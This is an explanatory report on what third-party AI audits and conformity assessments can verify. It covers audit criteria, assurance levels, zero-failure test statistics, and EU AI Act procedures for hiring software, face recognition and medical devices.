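# What third-party AI audits and conformity assessments can verify about AI systems

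## What an audit is and what it can conclude

An audit is a structured check of whether something meets requirements set beforehand. Accountants audit company accounts, laboratories test toys and medical devices, and certification firms visit factories. Lawmakers and standards bodies now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence, especially to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Companies cite audit reports, certificates and CE marks (a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements) as evidence that an AI system is fair, safe or well managed. How much this evidence proves depends on what the auditor examined, which requirement they checked it against, and what information they had.

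An employer might use a vendor's CV-ranking tool to fill jobs in New York and Paris. The tool scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants, and recruiters then decide whom to interview. For the Paris jobs, the EU AI Act would require the vendor to assess whether the tool conforms to the Act's requirements. For the New York jobs, the city's Local Law 144 calls for a bias audit by an independent auditor. Either company could also ask a certifier to examine how it governs its AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard.

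### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

An audit starts from a claim, such as that a tool is fair to women. "Fair" has no single test, so someone has to choose a criterion, a condition that an auditor can check. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the criterion and states a conclusion. That conclusion is limited to what the criterion covers and the evidence supports, even if the claim is broader.

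The choice of criterion can determine an audit's result. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and the two measures can give different results.

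The CV-ranking tool raises the same difficulty. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 90 of the women. It passes an audit that requires women to advance at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate, since 45% is nine-tenths of 50%. Suppose also that experienced recruiters read all 400 CVs and judge 100 men and 100 women qualified, and that the tool advanced 80 of those men but only 50 of those women. The same tool then fails an audit that requires qualified applicants to have equal chances. Both audits are correct, so someone who hears only that the tool "passed a fairness audit" cannot know which criterion it met.

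The evidence also limits what the auditor can conclude. If all 400 applications came through the New York office last spring, the conclusion covers only that office, that period and the version of the tool then in use. It doesn't cover applicants in Paris, who write in another language and lay out their CVs differently, and it may not cover the tool after its next update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, warns that changes to a model, to the software around it or to users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions stop holding.

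*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) turns this scheme into a working procedure called a criterion audit. An independent outside auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or a similar framework. The auditor must be able to observe or verify each criterion and answer it unambiguously, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. The criteria should be public and standardised, auditors should have standard training and accreditation, and at least some of the results should be made public.

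The auditor first learns what the system does and what role it has in the company being audited. The company then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary view and checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. A public report gives the result for each criterion and the auditor's overall opinion, and a certificate records whether the system passed.

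Under this procedure, the company tests the system and the auditor checks the company's work. Lam and colleagues concede that having the auditor test the system directly may guard better against rubber-stamping. They prefer checking because it suits companies with many algorithms, and because auditors who ran the tests would have to judge the rigour of their own work. These reasons have some merit, but an auditor who works from submitted evidence depends heavily on what the company chose to test. All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that has performed New York bias audits with this framework, so they know the practical obstacles well but also have a commercial stake in the method.

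### Who does the checking, and what they issue

The field takes its vocabulary from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 (SIST, 2020, Slovenian edition), which sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the tool checks it, such as an employer before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the tool.

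An outside consultant who performs internal audits on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. A conformity assessment does not necessarily involve an outside assessor either. Under the AI Act, providers of hiring software follow an internal procedure with no outside assessment body (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent even if the company under audit pays the fee, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is the norm in financial auditing.

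The standard also separates several activities that everyday speech runs together under "audit" or "certified".

| Activity | What the assessor does | Example with the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory runs 3,000 CVs through the tool and counts the ones it misreads |
| Inspection | Examines the object and decides whether it meets detailed requirements, or uses professional judgement to apply general ones | An expert works through the tool's screens and judges whether recruiters can properly overrule a ranking |
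| Product certification | As a third party, states that a product meets specified requirements | A certifier states that a particular version of the tool meets a technical standard |
| Management-system certification | As a third party, states that an organisation's policies and processes meet a standard | A certifier states that the vendor's way of developing and monitoring AI meets a standard |
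| Accreditation | Formally recognises a certifier or laboratory as competent, impartial and consistent | An accreditation body examines the certifier's work |

When a vendor issues such a statement about its own product, the statement is called a "declaration"; certification always comes from a third party. Every such statement has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and the scope matters more than the word "certified". A certificate for the vendor's management system, for example, contains no finding about how the tool ranks women's CVs. Accreditation is an assessment of the certifier. In the EU, according to Jacobs and colleagues, private assessment bodies check products, and a single national accreditation body, a public authority, assesses and monitors those bodies. This gives a buyer some reason to trust the certifier's competence, but the accreditation body does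 not certify the vendor's tool. According to SIST's edition, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion directly, for example that a company's statement is correct in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and reports only whether they found signs of an important error.

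Suppose the vendor publishes a statement that women and men advanced at similar rates last year. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the data team and check whether the quarterly totals seem plausible. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably sample individual applications from the logs and recompute the rates, test the controls that stop staff from dropping records, and ask the employer for its own figures.

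According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, which is a matter of professional judgement, and limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial comfort to just short of reasonable assurance. For that reason, the auditor's report has to summarise the procedures performed. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor who could not examine something important has to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

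Raising the level of assurance from limited to reasonable does not make an unsuitable criterion suitable. For example, an auditor may be very sure that 45% of women advanced without knowing whether they were the right women to advance.

Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors have a more limited mandate. For advanced AI, they propose four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible.

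### Procedures, systems and results

An auditor may examine an organisation's procedures, a particular system, or what happened to people when someone used it. For the CV-ranking tool, an auditor of procedures would check whether the vendor has a rule for testing each release for bias, whether a named person has the power to change the product, and whether records show that the tests took place. To audit the system, someone has to run CVs through a specific version of it. To audit results, the auditor tracks the employer's real applicants to see who got interviews and jobs.

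A good finding about a vendor's testing procedure, its tool or the resulting hiring decisions does not establish that the other two are sound. The vendor can follow its procedure exactly and still release a tool that ranks badly, if the procedure tests for the wrong thing. A tool can also score applicants well and still contribute to lopsided hiring. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring system that displays candidates page by page, so that those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. A small difference in scores near the page break can then become a large difference in who gets a call, and an auditor who tested only the scores would miss it. Hiring figures may also look good only because recruiters correct a poor ranking.

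This is why their criteria for New York's law cover governance and risk assessment as well as the comparison of group rates, which is the only analysis the law explicitly requires. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about whole companies. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the organisation's overall risk.

### What a clean test supports

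Some claims about a system come down to how often it fails, and here simple arithmetic shows what an auditor may conclude. Suppose a laboratory feeds the tool 3,000 CVs and looks for one kind of failure: the software misreads a CV and drops a suitable applicant to the bottom of the list. It finds none. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

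(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported operations with no complications to use it, and said it applies to samples larger than 30. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is one in 1,000, so the result still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. A tool with that failure rate would pass all of the laboratory's tests about one time in twenty.

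The bound describes a bad case, and the most likely rate is lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5*n*) as the best estimate when no failures have been observed, which here comes to about 130 failures in a million. An employer comparing two tools might reasonably use that estimate, but an auditor needs the bound to claim that the failure rate is below a given level.

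A test run that produces no harmful outputs is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a run should shift the odds between a given rate of harmful outputs and half that rate. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run of 458 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 10. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts them by a factor of only about 1.3.

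Most real systems fail occasionally, so the laboratory needs a larger sample. Suppose the laboratory wants to show that the tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and the true rate is about half that. The confidence interval that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies to this situation implies testing roughly 7,700 randomly chosen cases for 95% confidence. The laboratory would expect only about four failures in that sample, and with so few, the approximation behind the interval understates the number of cases needed.

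All these figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. If the laboratory made its 3,000 CVs by changing names and dates on 30 originals, it has run closer to 30 tests, and the bound is nearer 10%. If only 60 of the CVs were in French, the bound for French CVs is 3/60, or 5%. Even small differences in input can change how a model behaves. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which minor changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. Bias needs a different calculation because it appears as a gap between groups, which no single CV can reveal. The auditor therefore needs enough people in every group.

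Even a sound bound on the failure rate can produce a pass or fail only after somebody decides what rate is tolerable. Aviation has such a limit, which Levy and Perl give as one failure in a billion working hours for a safety-critical function such as flight control. By the rule of three, testing alone would need three billion failure-free hours to support that figure, and aviation's software standard also requires a fully traceable development process. Levy and Perl find no comparable number in the EU AI Act or the other major AI frameworks, and propose that a public authority set one before any testing begins. Where neither a law nor a standard sets the figure, whoever commissions or runs the test also decides what counts as passing.

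## How the EU AI Act assesses hiring software

The EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for most of its hiring software requirements, and it leaves vendors to judge whether their own tools meet them. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act draws on European product safety rules, under which a conformity assessment determines whether a product meets the law and technical standards spell out what meeting it involves. The Act calls the vendor of the CV-ranking tool the *provider*, because it sells the tool under its own name, and the employer in Paris the *deployer*. The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, a vendor may sell such a tool in the EU without assessing it under the Act.

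### Why the tool is high-risk

The Act reserves its detailed requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

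The classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical file. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a disclaimer does not exclude a use that the rest of the marketing promotes. A vendor could not sell "document ranking software", demonstrate it on CVs and then rely on a line in the terms of service that forbids using it for hiring.

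Leaving the final decision to recruiters does not change how the tool is classified. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a very similar tool, which the Commission classes as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can override its ranking.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission's examples include software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership, schedules interviews, files CVs in a searchable database or looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring.

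A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. The CV-ranking tool does this to every applicant. If a vendor adds a button to its CV database that sorts results by fit for the job, it has probably turned an exempt filing system into a ranking tool.

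The provider makes this classification itself, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the rules for products on sale. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider that claims the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, shorten the database entry. The provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds, so outsiders can see which condition it claims but not why it believes the condition applies.

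An employer can also become a provider. Suppose that instead of buying a ranking tool, the Paris firm sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its CVs, although the chatbot's maker has clearly specified that it must not be turned into a high-risk system. The firm may then have changed the chatbot's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it would take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The maker would normally have to supply documents and technical access for that assessment, but it is exempt because it ruled out high-risk use, so the firm might have to assess a system whose workings it cannot see.

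### What the requirements ask for

Articles 9 to 15 cover the system, and Article 17 covers the provider's organisation. Each includes some requirements that an outsider could measure or confirm and others that call for judgement.

| Article | What the provider must do | What an outsider could check | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds it has set in advance | Whether the thresholds predate the tests, and whether the tool met them | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
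| 10, data | Use relevant, "sufficiently representative" data and examine them for bias | Each group's share of the data | How much representation suffices, and which differences amount to bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Keep a current file on design, data, tests and limits | Whether the file contains every item the Act lists | Whether the file demonstrates compliance |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Whether the tool logs its rankings | Which events the logs need to capture |
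| 13, instructions | Tell the employer the tool's purpose, accuracy and limits | Whether the figures match the test results | Whether a recruiter can understand them |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, overrule and stop the tool | Whether the override works | Whether recruiters oversee the tool effectively |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy | Whether the declared accuracy is correct | Whether that accuracy is appropriate |
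| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Whether staff followed the procedures | Whether the procedures are rigorous enough for the risk |

Suppose the vendor declares, as its measure of accuracy, that 88% of the CVs that two recruiters judged qualified land in the top half of the ranking. A laboratory with the same CVs could repeat the measurement and catch a false figure, but it could not show that 88% is too low, because the Act sets no minimum. The Act also doesn't specify what a hiring tool should be accurate about. If the vendor measures agreement with recruiters, the tool scores well for copying their habits, including bad ones. If the vendor measures later job performance, it has data only on people whom employers hired.

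Article 9 requires the provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing. This prevents the provider from picking a convenient threshold after seeing the results, at least if somebody checks the dates, but the provider can still pick an easy one at the start.

Whether training data are "sufficiently representative" can be checked partly by counting. Suppose applicants over 55 make up 12% of applicants in Paris but supplied only 3% of the CVs in the training data. If the data set has 200,000 CVs, that 3% is 6,000, which could still be enough for the tool to rank older applicants well. In a data set of 2,000 CVs, a proportional 12% would be only 240. Comparing percentages therefore doesn't show whether the data suffice, and the vendor has to look at how well the tool ranks each group.

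Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it does not specify a fairness metric. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could therefore report that women and men advance at similar rates and leave out the wider gap in rates between qualified women and qualified men. An authority might object, but it would have to base its objection on the Act's general wording.

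To test for bias by ethnic origin or disability, the vendor needs personal data that EU law restricts. The amended Act lets providers use such data where strictly necessary, for instance when synthetic or anonymised data would not reveal the bias. It extends this permission to deployers but does not require them to run any test. Under the Act's safeguards, the provider may not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside auditor who arrives a year later may therefore be unable to rerun the bias test.

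Human oversight can similarly exist without being effective. An engineer can confirm in minutes that the override button works, but a recruiter who opens only the first 20 of 400 ranked CVs will seldom notice a reason to use it.

The provider may scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as the system remains rigorous enough to comply. Small and medium-sized companies, and those in the next size category up, may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Hiring software often comes from small vendors, so many of its technical files may take this shorter form.

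### How the vendor assesses its own tool

Article 43(2) assigns hiring software to a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body (an assessment organisation that a member state has designated). The Act can involve a notified body for some other systems, such as certain face recognition tools. Internal control consists of three checks by the provider, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page gives in full.

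The vendor first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. For the CV-ranking tool, staff would confirm that the company has a written procedure for testing each release, someone responsible for it, and a way to report serious incidents.

Next, the vendor examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Its reviewers read the accuracy results, the description of the training CVs and the risk analysis. Annex VI does not require a new test at this point, so the reviewers may rely on results already in the documentation.

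In the third check, reviewers compare the file with how the vendor built and tested the tool. If, according to the file, engineers removed photographs from every CV before training and tested the tool on French applications, the reviewers should find the code and test records that confirm this. They also check that the vendor's plan for monitoring the tool after sale matches the file.

Annex VI sets no sample size for any of these checks, and it does not bar the people who wrote the file from reviewing it.

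If the vendor concludes that the tool conforms, it signs an EU declaration of conformity. In the declaration, the vendor identifies itself and the tool, states that the tool meets the Act's requirements and lists any standards it applied. By signing, the vendor takes legal responsibility for that statement and must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. The vendor also affixes the CE mark, digitally for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. A substantial modification, such as an unplanned change that affects compliance, requires a new assessment.

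### What the CE mark tells an employer or an applicant

No third party takes part in any of these steps. The mark on the CV-ranking tool therefore means only that the vendor has declared, under its own responsibility, that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

This is still of some use to the employer in Paris. The declaration identifies a company that an authority can fine, and the vendor must keep a technical file that the authority can demand. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. But the full file is not public, and the Act gives buyers no general right to read it. An employer who wants to see the test reports has to ask for them in the contract.

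The CE mark does not show how well a hiring tool works on the employer's own applicants. If the vendor tested mostly CVs from large technology companies, a hospital hiring nurses would learn little from the declared accuracy. But buyers can tell whether a notified body took part in the assessment under the Act, because its identification number follows the mark. A hiring tool that has gone through internal control alone has no such number.

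An applicant may never see the mark, because the employer is the one who uses the software. Once the rules apply, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant may be able to ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, and can complain to a market surveillance authority. None of this shows her how the tool ranked equally qualified people, which is the comparison that matters most to her.

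### The missing standards

Harmonised standards could settle some of the questions that the Act leaves to the vendor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they turn legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, publishes a reference to a standard, a system that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A vendor does not have to use a standard, but without one it must justify its own interpretation of "appropriate".

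Most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, describes the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June 2025. They then adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

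EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Official Journal published the reference to the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the step five days later. Because its reference is in the Official Journal, EN 18286 now gives a presumption of conformity.

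That presumption is narrow because EN 18286 covers how a provider should define, run and maintain its quality management system, the subject of Article 17. It is a different standard from ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its CVs are representative or its rankings accurate. According to the Parliament's timeline, the other standards were still in development in October 2026. The Commission lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among their subjects. Until they are available, a vendor can truthfully advertise that it meets a harmonised standard under the AI Act, even though no such standard yet covers how its tool behaves.

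The committees that write these standards will decide questions the legislature left open, such as how to measure bias or what a test report must contain. Outsiders have trouble following that work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

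### When the rules apply

The late standards also changed the timetable. The Act's requirements for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026, before vendors had any harmonised standard to follow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the delay in the standards as one reason for amending the Act, along with the slow creation of national systems for supervision and conformity assessment. The Regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force three days later.

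The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are connected with products under Annex I. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities started enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026.

If a vendor put a CV-ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if the vendor significantly changes its design from that date on. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged tool for years without anyone having assessed it under the Act. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If a hiring tool has no CE mark in 2028, the vendor may have broken the law, or the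 tool may have been on the market before the rules applied.

### Checks after sale

Because nobody outside the provider checks a hiring tool before sale, the Act relies heavily on oversight afterwards. The provider must collect information about how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents. A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and the training and testing data sets. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. If the authority finds a breach, it can order corrections or take the tool off the market.

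A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extend this lower cap to somewhat larger firms.

A national authority normally supervises a hiring tool if the vendor bought its language model from another company. If the same company or group made both the model and the tool, the amendments give exclusive responsibility to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent experts and auditors. This access is much deeper than a buyer's and could support much firmer conclusions, but only about the tools the office chooses to investigate.

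Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation they need for their work. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or employer if necessary. An equality body that suspects a hiring tool of discriminating therefore depends on how quickly that authority acts.

### Is self-assessment enough?

Recital 125, in the Act's preamble, gives a practical reason for having providers themselves assess most high-risk systems outside regulated products, "at least in an initial phase". It accepts the value of outside assessment but notes that certifiers' experience is in product safety and that AI poses different risks. Certifiers know how to test whether a machine guard will hold, but few have had to decide whether a ranking treats older applicants fairly. If every hiring tool needed an outside assessment, vendors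 might wait months for an assessor, and a bad tool might be approved by an inexperienced assessor whose approval would seem more authoritative than the vendor's own.

That is a fair argument for phasing in outside assessment, but a weaker one for long-term self-assessment. Assessors gain experience by doing assessments, and a firm has little reason to train them for work the law does not require.

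The other practical objection to outside assessment is cost. An outside assessor charges a fee and takes time, and the vendor would pay again after each substantial modification. This would be hardest on small vendors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did little except provide more time. On that view, compulsory outside assessment would make the problem worse. But self-assessment moves part of the cost to buyers. If 300 employers buy the same tool and want more than the vendor's word, each has to pay for its own investigation, even though one outside assessment could have served them all.

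Critics of self-assessment can point out that the vendor profits from the sale and also chooses the accuracy measure, sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can reach the answer it wants without lying, by resolving each doubtful point in its own favour. Defenders can reply that the vendor signs a legal declaration, keeps records that an authority may inspect and risks a large fine. An outside assessor whom the vendor pays also has an incentive to please the vendor.

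The threat of a fine deters vendors more when they think an inspection is likely. Preparation for enforcement has been poor so far. When the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had not yet designated their enforcement bodies. Member states have until December 2027 to prepare for hiring tools, so this may improve.

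After-sale checks also work less well for hiring software than for many consumer products. The owner of a toaster that catches fire knows something went wrong and can report it. A qualified applicant who never gets an interview can't tell whether the tool ranked her too low, the recruiter skipped her CV or someone else was better. Complaints will therefore miss most errors. The tool's logs could reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants that no single applicant could see, but only if someone with access looks for it.

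The requirements would be just as vague if an outside body did the assessment. The Act gives no number that a notified body, or the company itself, could use to decide whether 88% accuracy is "appropriate". A notified body would have less stake in the result and might also know competing tools, which would help, but two competent assessors could still reach opposite answers. The unfinished standards matter more to that problem than the choice of assessor.

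Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission later require notified bodies to assess hiring tools, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available. Direct evidence of how well internal control works for hiring tools cannot begin to accumulate until the rules apply in December 2027.

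## How the EU AI Act assesses face recognition and medical devices

Vendors of hiring tools assess their own products, but the makers of some other high-risk systems must satisfy a notified body. This requirement can apply to biometric systems, which use features such as faces or voices to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. It also applies to AI in many products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. Suppose a concert arena wants software that compares each visitor's face with photographs of 500 people it has banned, and a hospital wants software that marks possible tumours on chest scans.

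### When face recognition needs an outside assessor

The arena's software counts as remote biometric identification because it identifies people at a distance, without their participation. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face falls outside this category because it only confirms a claimed identity.

Article 43(1) sometimes gives the vendor of such software a choice of procedure. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), sets out the options in a non-binding guide. The vendor may follow Annex VI, the internal control that hiring vendors use, or Annex VII, in which a notified body does the assessment. It has this choice only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes where suitable standards are missing. Any of four conditions makes Annex VII compulsory:

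- Harmonised standards do not exist, and neither do common specifications.
- The vendor has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the vendor has not applied them.
- The Official Journal published the standard with a restriction. In this case Annex VII is compulsory only for the restricted part.

If the missing standards are not ready when the rules take effect in December 2027, and the Commission has written no common specifications, every vendor of remote face recognition will need an assessment by a notified body. Once the standards are ready, a vendor that applies them in full can assess itself, and it will also judge whether it has applied them in full.

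Under Annex VII, a vendor that sells to police, immigration or asylum authorities cannot choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority for that field acts as the notified body, or the European Data Protection Supervisor if the customer is an EU institution. According to AESIA, the market surveillance authority may be a data protection authority or one that already supervises police or border control. This arrangement removes the commercial tie between vendor and assessor, but the authority that approves a system may later have to investigate it, and finding a fault could mean admitting its own mistake. The rule applies only to assessments under Annex VII. As Article 43(1) is worded, a vendor that has applied all the standards may choose internal control instead, even if its customer is the police.

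### What the notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the vendor asks a notified body to assess its quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. The vendor must declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, which stops it from running several assessments at once and keeping the most favourable.

The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17. For the arena's software, its auditors might pick one release and check the records to see who tested it, what error rates they found and who approved it. The notified body then sends the vendor its decision, with reasons. If the vendor later wants to change the quality management system or use it for another AI system, it has to tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

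The body then turns to the software itself. Annex VII gives it several kinds of evidence, some of them only under certain conditions.

| Evidence | When the notified body can get it | Use in assessing the arena's software |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always | Check the design, the declared accuracy and the tests behind it |
| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires | Count how many older women or dark-skinned men the photographs show |
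| More evidence or tests from the vendor | When it asks for them | Have the vendor test faces in poor light |
| Its own tests | When the vendor's tests do not satisfy it | Run new photographs through the software |
| The trained model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed | Look inside the model for the cause of an unexplained error |

An assessor with access to the data can catch faults that might not show in a report. If photographs of the same people appear in both the training set and the test set, the vendor has tested the software on faces it was trained on, and the measured accuracy will be too high. The assessor can find the overlap by comparing the two sets.

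Bias testing may be harder to check. Vendors are not allowed to share the sensitive data they use to look for bias, such as ethnic origin, with other parties, and it is unclear whether a notified body counts as another party. If it does, it could see the photographs but not the labels it needs to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

Under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether the vendor's tests are good enough. If they are, the body need not run its own. A certificate may therefore rest on either months of independent testing or a careful reading of the vendor's results.

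An assessor may examine a model's parameters only after exhausting the other reasonable options, and even then EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property applies. Measuring error rates doesn't require this access, because the assessor can submit pairs of photographs and count the wrong answers. Access matters more for finding rare failures that ordinary photographs would not trigger, such as a pattern on a pair of glasses that makes the software mistake one person for another.

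If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate identifies the vendor and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. If the software does not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the vendor must retrain the system before applying again.

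After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the certified software again. The vendor must let the notified body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the system. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits take place or require any of them to be unannounced. Medical device law is stricter on both points. AESIA describes annual audits and unannounced visits, and the EU tightened the rules on unannounced visits after the PIP breast implant scandal.

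AESIA says that medical devices in Spain take an average of 6 to 12 months from application to approval, and that this has recently reached 18 months. If face recognition assessments also took 18 months, a vendor would have had to apply by 2 June 2026 to finish by 2 December 2027.

### Expiry and changes to the system

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body may extend it by up to the same period after each reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the vendor corrects the fault in time. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that certificates under medical device law also expire after five years, and that the Commission has proposed replacing that limit with periodic reviews proportionate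 to risk.

Software can change many times in four years. The vendor has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

A substantial modification always requires a new assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the arena's vendor adds a feature that guesses whether visitors are angry, the software has a new purpose and needs another assessment.

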